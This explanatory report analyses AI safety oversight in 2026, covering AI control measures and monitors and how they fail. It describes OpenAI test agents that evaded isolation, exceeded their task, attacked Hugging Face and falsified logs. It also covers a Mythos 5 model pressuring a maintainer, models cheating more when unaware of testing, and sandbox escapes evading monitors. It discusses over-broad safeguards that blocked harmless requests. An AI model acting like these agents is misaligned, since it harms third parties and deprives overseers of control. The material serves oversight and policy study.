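When its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not using them to do work for its staff. The test used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95% of the agents involved to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

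About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. About 700 took part in the attack. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their task, and a few refused to join in.

Many of the agents were given exercises that were probably impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the exercises, and these made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed. METR found that within hours the agents could produce the expected answers without solving anything. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had found the answers honestly. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not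 check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One team saw examples of both late in the month |
| 26 June to 8 July | Gained administrator access to a shared software store, which later failed under their activity | Opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the store and resumed the tests |
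| 8 to 13 July | Re-established contact, then broke into Hugging Face's servers | Did not detect the attack |
| 13 to 19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster | Received an alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests |
| 20 to 21 July | | Connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and informed the public |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

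About eight weeks passed between the first warning and OpenAI's discovery that its agents were responsible. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that agents had built a message board. The security team happened to erase the board when it fixed the faults it knew about, but the agents soon made another. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

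OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the hacking tests. According to OpenAI, its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to spot this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and nobody had followed up effectively on what the team saw in May.

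The tests also lacked several protections that OpenAI applies to the models its customers use. In later experiments, adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software made a model over 100 times less likely to break into other systems during the same exercises. Testers have good reason to remove some safeguards, because they need to know what a model can do without them. But a company may then be running its strongest models with the fewest protections, so it has to isolate the tests more securely to compensate.

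OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These rules address both the missing monitoring and the slow response. The monitoring depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, as these agents did. The agents showed strong interest in falsifying records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain small, successful experiments in doing so, but METR found no comparable interest in disguising their reasoning.

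### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei had cited the attack in September as a reason to slow down. On 30 November, he announced a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run and a small restriction on the use of new models. For 14 days after training any model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic promises not to use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026) gives the exact wording in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The company describes the wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

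Amodei also wants a law covering every frontier developer. The proposed wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially. He wants to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without people taking part or understanding the process. He accepts that ordinary use of AI in AI research, such as writing code to filter data, has gone on for years and need not stop.

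This is much simpler than the adaptive speed limits that economists have proposed. A company can follow it without estimating the probability of a catastrophe, and an inspector can in principle check it against the company's records. But waiting is useful only if people learn something or build better protections in the meantime.

### What 14 days could reveal

The agents that attacked Hugging Face started their exercises on 7 and 8 July and began the attack on 11 July. Two weeks would have been long enough for this behaviour to appear, but whether a review would catch it depends on the kind of test. Testing one agent at a time would probably have missed it, because no agent would have managed the attack without the others. The agents most involved also worked on their exercises for an unusually long time.

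Understanding what happened takes longer. METR's investigators visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August, and substantially revised their account after the second and third visits. They already knew that an attack had taken place, so a tester with a new model and no particular suspicion would have a harder job. METR had two weeks with Claude Opus 5.5, which was enough time for only five tasks.

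Some faults would take longer than any of the proposed waits to appear. If a model put subtly harmful examples into its successor's training data, people might not see the effect until the successor was in use. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests starting with a 10-day wait and perhaps increasing it to 90 days, partly because problems with groups of agents, long jobs and memory are harder to find quickly.

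Anthropic's commitment, as worded, sets a length of time but no test that the model must pass at the end. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was much shorter, but it could have led to a decision to keep the model out of wide use. A 14-day wait would be a better safeguard if serious unanswered questions automatically extended it.

A waiting period before a model can do capabilities research would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would still have allowed training, when the agents first communicated, and safety-related testing, when the attack happened. Isolation and monitoring have to be in place before testing starts.

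### What continues during the wait

Researchers don't stop work while they wait, because they can use the previous model. Suppose research goes s₁ times as fast with the old model as it would without AI, and s₂ times as fast with the new one. A wait of w days then costs the company

w × (1 − s₁/s₂) days of progress.

If the old model makes research 1.7 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast, waiting 14 days to use the new model sets research back 2.1 days, and waiting 60 days sets it back 9. If the new model makes research 3.4 times as fast, the same 14-day wait sets it back 7 days. The wait causes little delay when the new model is a small improvement and more when it is a large one, which is also when a review is most useful.

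The total delay is larger because the wait recurs for each new model, and each late model also delays its successors. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how much later various milestones would arrive. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

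| Milestone | With a 14-day wait | With a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks later | About 3.5 to 5 months later, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days later | 126 days later, for a wait of 60 days |

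Both sets of estimates come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland calls his assumptions about the longer wait generous, because they have the rule starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement. He stresses that the results are very uncertain. Anthropic's promise covers fewer models and only one company.

Gould and Bostock point out that a 60-day wait would provide only about four months, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car. Lifland also wants a much greater slowdown, but thinks even the 14-day version is worth having, partly because it lets a company practise.

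Practice at withholding a finished model from its own researchers may help a company more than the delay itself. A company that has never done this doesn't know how to define capabilities research, which employees need exceptions or how to enforce the restriction. It is better to learn these things during a two-week wait than during an emergency.

### Who can check

Customers can't see whether Anthropic's researchers started using a new model on day 3 or day 15. The company also decides which models advance the frontier, when training has finished and which research counts as improving capabilities. Using the model to make training software faster clearly counts, but using it to fix a tool that safety and capabilities teams share is harder to classify.

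annawang proposes starting the clock when the developer sends an auditor a *hash*, a short code calculated from the model's exact weights. If someone changes the weights, the code changes too, so the developer can't later substitute another version. Until the wait ends, employees could use that version only for safety testing. This is stricter than Anthropic's promise, which blocks only capabilities research. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use for one specific purpose, such as deploying a repaired model against a harmful one.

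The hash shows which version the developer registered and when, but not whether anyone used the model before the deadline. To check this, an inspector needs the company's records of who ran which model and enough familiarity with the research to recognise a misleading description of it.

### Embedded evaluators

Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, outside specialists with ongoing access to a company, much as its employees have. In September he said they would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for other companies, and the work had begun by the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He wants the law to require all frontier developers to do the same.

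METR's investigation at OpenAI illustrates how much more outsiders can learn when they can ask for further documents than when they only receive a finished report. The investigators spoke with nine of the company's researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning. The first set of transcripts was incomplete. When the investigators pointed this out, OpenAI gave them a much larger set, which changed their understanding of the incident.

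OpenAI still controlled parts of METR's investigation. The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that, except where noted, no removal affected its main conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards and of its response. METR also admits that it had to consider whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting choices.

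Three people could not read all the material, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running the same model had joined the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Permanent evaluators would have more time, but they would face the same problem every day in a company where agents produce much of the work.

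Embedded evaluators might have helped most in May, when one team at OpenAI saw the warning signs but the information didn't reach the people who needed it. Someone with access to several teams and a duty to report outside the company could have connected the observations earlier. That person would need more independence than METR had in August. Amodei cites the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks as a precedent, but those supervisors work for the regulator. Evaluators have a reason to be cautious about criticising a company that chooses them and can end their access.

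Logging incidents would also help, and is less demanding. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log every incident in which agents clearly violate their developers' intentions, and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. METR has documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies. A common log would make it easier to recognise when several incidents are signs of the same problem.

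### Does EU law cover models under test?

The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers tests like the ones at OpenAI. On a broad reading it does, because the company was testing unreleased software, and computer crime and liability law would apply to what happened instead.

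Other parts of the Act support a narrower reading of the exemption. The Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from a model's development as well as its sale and use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though OpenAI's tests don't fit that description well because the agents were supposed to stay in a closed environment.

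The exemption may cover one of the two models involved but not the other. It is easiest to defend for the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI never intended to sell it. GPT-5.6 Sol went on public sale on 9 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it is harder to argue that work with Sol after that date took place before release. If the broad reading is accepted, the Act will apply least to models that a company keeps for itself, however capable they are and however much of its research they do.

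## Monitoring models in use

After release, people give a model tasks that its developer never tested, and some users keep looking for ways around its safeguards. Monitoring therefore has to continue for as long as the model is in use. It can cover the growth of capabilities, the behaviour of models and their users, or harm in the world. Evidence for each of these comes from different sources and arrives at different speeds.

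| What people monitor | Data | Who or what reviews the data | Result | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores of successive models on the same tests | Developers and outside testers such as AISI and METR | Trends, and decisions about which safeguards a model needs | Days to weeks after a model is ready to test |
| Behaviour of models and users | Requests, answers, agents' actions and written reasoning, account records | Classifiers and other AI models, then staff | A blocked answer, a closed account, a corrected fault | Seconds for one request, months for some patterns |
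| Harm in the world | Reports from victims, security firms, doctors, police and journalists | Company investigators, government agencies, researchers | Warnings, repairs, better tests | Days to years |

Gaps in one kind of evidence are hard to fill with another. AISI's tests of more than 30 frontier systems show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone is using it that way. A developer's logs show what people asked for, though usually not what they did with the answer. A fraud victim may never learn that an AI system wrote the messages.

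### From a flagged request to a closed account

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes most of the steps in a usage-monitoring system. With details from the company's later publications, they run roughly as follows:

1. Classifiers check the user's request and the model's answer in real time. Anthropic can run several at once, each looking for a different kind of harm. Other software compares uploaded images with a database of known child abuse images.
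2. If a classifier flags something, the system reacts immediately. It can add instructions that steer the model towards a safer answer, pass the request to a weaker model or stop the answer altogether.
3. The system escalates some conversations for human review, with a score that tells staff which to read first.
4. Staff look for a pattern in the account's other activity, because a single request seldom reveals what someone intends.
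5. If they suspect a violation, they can warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or terminate the account, according to Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026).
6. The company uses confirmed cases and false alarms to improve the classifiers.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also had Claude assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains that after each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation, and gives its reasons in one sentence. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words.

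Zhang and colleagues compared the self-assessments with the verdicts of a stronger classifier. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, Fable 5's self-assessments caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement between two AI systems, so they don't account for misuse that both missed. The method has nevertheless revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

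Agents need closer monitoring because they can do damage even when the user means no harm. Developers commonly have a second AI model review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and block actions before they cause harm. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term *monitorability* for how well people can tell what a system is doing from such evidence.

### Rare harms and false alarms

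Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when what it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 100 of ten million sessions are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 90 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of sessions that are harmful, s is the share of harmful sessions the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. When harm is this rare, catching the last few harmful sessions hardly changes the result. If the classifier caught all 100, about 1% of its alarms would be real. Reducing f helps much more:

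| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real, if the classifier catches 90 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 47% |

If a reviewer needs five minutes per alarm, the 10,090 alarms in the original example would take about 840 hours, or five months of full-time work. Developers therefore put a slower, more careful check between the classifier and the reviewer. A second check that kept 90% of the real alarms and let through 1% of the false ones would leave 81 real alarms and 100 false ones. One person could read those in two days, but the system would miss 19 harmful sessions instead of 10. A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

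In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a simple first scan of 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found four such incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about. No realistically sized staff could have read 9.2 million transcripts, so the result depends heavily on Claude having recognised any incidents they contained.

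### What false alarms cost users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Ten million sessions could therefore have up to 500,000 interruptions. If nearly all of the interrupted sessions were harmless, that would be up to 50 times as many false alarms as in the worked example.

The two rates measure different things. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers cover whole subjects, so many of these interruptions were correct under the classifier's own rules, even if the user meant no harm. A session can also contain many requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, independently of one another, a session of 50 has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm, so people who give a model long jobs will be interrupted far more often than people who ask one question.

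In the worked example, the classifier stops about 111 harmless sessions for every harmful one. If 5% of sessions triggered it and it still caught 90 of the harmful ones, the ratio would be more than 5,500 to one. That may be acceptable if each harmful session could lead to an epidemic and the other users still get an answer from a weaker model, but it would be far too high for a spam filter. A developer can also use the same classifier for both mild and severe responses, switching models at a low level of suspicion and closing an account only at a much higher one.

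Early on, asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" was enough to trigger the switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Users also reported that harmless requests tripped the safeguards and that some sessions stopped partway through a task, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

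Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends the broad block on the grounds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. The company had built in a *safety margin*, which blocks requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones. For the August update, it rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier to recognise more harmless uses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists benefited much less than patients and students.

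This is a reasonable defence for a two-month block that the company works to narrow. But Anthropic also found that safeguards can make a model worse at work outside the blocked subjects. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in the company's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its hacking safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. Passing requests to a weaker model can also create a security problem. paddo reports that in Anthropic's tests of attacks on Fable 5.1, every successful attack happened while the weaker model was answering.

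### Patterns across many conversations

Someone planning a crime can divide it into requests that look harmless separately. To detect this, Anthropic uses *hierarchical summarisation*, in which an AI model summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together for signs of misuse across the account. This can expose an automated propaganda campaign, for instance, even if none of its posts would break the rules on its own.

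Looking at accounts also reduces false alarms, at least in theory. If a harmless user has ten sessions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three or more alarms is about one in eight million. A user with ten harmful sessions would almost certainly reach three. But false alarms aren't independent in practice. A toxicologist may set off the same classifier every working day, and would look more suspicious than a criminal who makes only one dangerous request. Programmes that verify people's professions help because they give reviewers information that isn't in the conversation.

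Classifiers look for harms that somebody has already described. To find out what else people are doing, Anthropic uses Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which groups conversations by topic. In the design Anthropic published in 2024, an AI model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model then writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, because a topic that only a few people raised could identify them. Analysts see the topics and how common they are without having to read any conversations.

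Clio's protection for small groups also limits what it can detect. If 100 harmful sessions out of ten million each concern something different, Clio will probably discard them or absorb them into larger harmless groups. It is better at finding things that thousands of people have started doing, such as relying on a chatbot for emotional support. A developer can then write a test or a classifier for that behavior.

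### What threat reports reveal

Anthropic's investigators also compare account activity with outside information, such as reports from security firms and posts on hacker forums. The company publishes some of the results. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from a network of fake dating apps to surveillance systems for identifying dissidents. Other developers and governments can look for the same patterns elsewhere, though they may read about a case up to nine months after Anthropic stopped it.

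The report is a poor guide to how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases. It is better evidence of how methods spread. In late 2025, the company described suspected state-sponsored attackers who used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Zhang and colleagues note that by September 2026 criminal groups and politically motivated hackers were running similar campaigns.

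Only one of the September cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved a Fable or Mythos model. This could be because the stricter safeguards were working, because few people could use these models before June, or because nobody had discovered other misuse yet. A later report covering a full year of Fable would be much more informative.

### How incident reporting works in practice

In July 2026, AISI discovered that models under test had acted against real people. It had given Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise without the hacking safeguards that protect the public version. The model also had internet access, which was AISI's standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and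 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

AISI published an incident report on 4 August and paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes what it changed before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. The incident report was useful within days for making tests more secure, but explaining the model's behaviour took nearly three months, until AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October.

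Incident reporting depends heavily on finding the right records, as four incidents at Anthropic show. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it came across another set of tests with internet access that it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

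A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, even if the law requires reporting. Real-time monitoring would have been more useful than a better reporting form, both in January and at OpenAI in May. Reports are most valuable for helping other organisations avoid the same mistake, and Anthropic and AISI both published enough detail for that.

### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

In May 2026, AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that the methods people use to oversee AI might become less reliable as models improved. The paper drew on 25 expert interviews and considered audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had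 expected.

Models can now do more thinking without writing it down. AISI gave models mathematics problems and didn't let them show their working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed only six-minute problems. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a bad plan only if the model writes the plan out, and a model that can solve a 40-minute problem without showing its working can leave much of its reasoning unwritten.

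AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified information out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still had difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only what models could do when instructed, so the results don't show how often models hide information in ordinary use.

AISI then had models try to escape a simulated *sandbox*, an environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. The monitor could see the agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model that AISI identified only by the codename DERWENT reached 32%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

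The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. At most about 16% of all runs therefore ended in an undetected escape. The 45% figure is more relevant to a model that tries to escape, whether on its own or because someone has persuaded it to, and the 16% figure is more relevant to how Mythos 5.2 responded to this test. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards for the test.

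Developers have found similar changes in their own tests. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, 凤凰网 reports, and OpenAI found a marked decline in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack, Astra often wrote shorter reasoning that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had published a much more reassuring finding that reasoning models struggled to control what they wrote, even when they knew about the monitoring. But it had warned that larger models had more control, so the finding, like the inability arguments discussed earlier, applied to particular models and soon needed checking again.

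The decline did not surprise those who had promoted this kind of monitoring. In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere had called such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. When critics reacted with alarm to the Astra results, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that confused reporting could start "a race into unmonitorability" (The Next Web, 2026). His colleague Tomek Korbak was openly worried and said that OpenAI had no good substitute for monitoring written reasoning.

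AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. That fits the evidence from the summer, when OpenAI's agents discussed much of their attack on Hugging Face in plain language. Even when Astra agents tried to tamper with their own logs, their reasoning revealed it. But AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning should therefore measure how well this works for each new model, and restrict agents' access more when it works less well.

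### When models suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

The 96% figure measures how often the question of being in a test came up, not how often the model concluded that it was in one or whether it then behaved differently. In its own audits, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for an effect on behaviour. In 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three other recent Claude models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic didn't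 report whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

A small experiment suggests that a model can cheat much less when it is told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. A tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative, so the factor of five may not apply to anything else.

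Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated the same situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for this belief. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model wrote that nothing was real. This is sensible, because a model that can convince itself during a test that it is in a simulation can do the same in real use.

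Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in versions of the same situation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. An improvement that came from training should carry over to real use, but one that came from awareness of the test may not.

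Tests before release are therefore still good at finding faults, but they have become weaker evidence that a model has none. Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behaviour, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score may be weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model had a reason to do badly.

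Testers can respond by making tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that imitates the environments in which agents normally work, and OpenAI's replays of real conversations serve a similar purpose. But tests will have to become more realistic as models improve. A better measure would be whether a model can tell tests from real work. If it suspects ordinary jobs of being tests just as often, its behaviour in tests may still be representative. Checking this requires records of real use, so evaluation awareness makes monitoring after release more important even as monitoring becomes harder.

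### Privacy and cost

One objection to usage monitoring is that it scrutinizes millions of people's conversations to find a few offenders. Automated checks partly address this, since no person sees most of the conversations. But the false alarms in the worked example would still send about 10,000 harmless conversations to reviewers. Lowering the false-alarm rate therefore protects privacy as well as saving money.

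Keeping records for monitoring makes it harder to protect customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps business customers' requests for 30 days. It says it logs every time a person views them, doesn't train models on them, and almost always deletes them on time. Customers who handle medical records or trade secrets may still be unable to accept this. For them, the company began a public trial in November of a system that looks for misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). This is a good compromise if an outsider has stolen an honest customer's password, but it may work less well if the customer is the one misusing the model.

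Users also have an interest in knowing when a safeguard has affected them. Anthropic originally planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing rival frontier models without telling the people affected. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but reversed the decision after the plan became public, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Secrecy makes a safeguard harder to get around, but users who don't know they were wrongly restricted can't complain, so the company loses one of its best sources of information about its classifier's mistakes.

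The amount of computation is easier to reduce. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, but running a simple check on every conversation and a more intensive one on the few it flags takes far less computation than running the intensive check on all of them. Monitoring is still limited by the number of people available to review cases, especially those who know enough virology or network security to judge the difficult ones.

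### Open weights

None of this monitoring works for a model that people run on their own computers. A determined criminal can avoid monitoring by running a model some months behind the best, and AISI's estimate that this lag is four to seven months for hacking suggests that it is shrinking. If misuse declines on a monitored service, some of it may have moved to models that people run themselves.

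Other kinds of monitoring still work for open models. Anyone can test their capabilities. Many people use them through hosting companies, which could run their own classifiers. Banks, hospitals and network operators can watch for fraud and break-ins without knowing which model an attacker used.

Monitoring the leading hosted models also gives some warning about open ones. If criminals find a new use for a hosted model in March, they will probably be able to do the same by autumn with an open model, where no developer can close their accounts. The warning helps only if the developer shares its findings in time for others to prepare, and a threat report published nine months after the first case would be too late.

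## Acting on warning signs: thresholds, pauses and legal powers

Monitoring protects people only if somebody acts on the findings. In May 2026, one team at OpenAI noticed agents bypassing their restrictions, but the tests continued for weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though its expert testers thought the update felt slightly off. People can act on a warning much faster if they have decided beforehand how to respond to each finding and who gives the order. Many frontier developers now publish frameworks that are supposed to set this out, and some governments have given themselves powers to intervene.

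### How a threshold is meant to work

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on such thresholds in September 2023. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic would need better protection against misuse and theft. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted similar frameworks.

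Developers test only from time to time, so they need a warning before a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic's 2023 policy measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold, and Anthropic would test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning in one round could therefore have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, which left a safety margin of a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). Anthropic would also test every three months, to catch gains from better tools and further training.

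Anthropic's public log of changes (2026) records problems in the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, and it admitted that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. Better tests are worth some delay, but if models' time horizons double every four months, they grow 2.8-fold in six months, compared with 1.7-fold in three.

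Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still current in early December, sets out four thresholds. For each, it lists the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with a basic science education make chemical or biological weapons of a known kind | Classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, paid attacks on the safeguards, protection against theft | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
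| Replace the few experts who could design new weapons of this kind | The same protections, applied to more subjects | The same argument, extended to well-funded teams |
| Commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, and how the company monitors them | A strong argument that the systems won't do this |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that even state-backed teams and malicious employees couldn't use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

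For now, Anthropic tests for the last of these abilities only in AI research. It counts the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, doubled progress would mean 81-fold growth. The policy doesn't specify which tests Anthropic will use to judge whether the threshold has been crossed.

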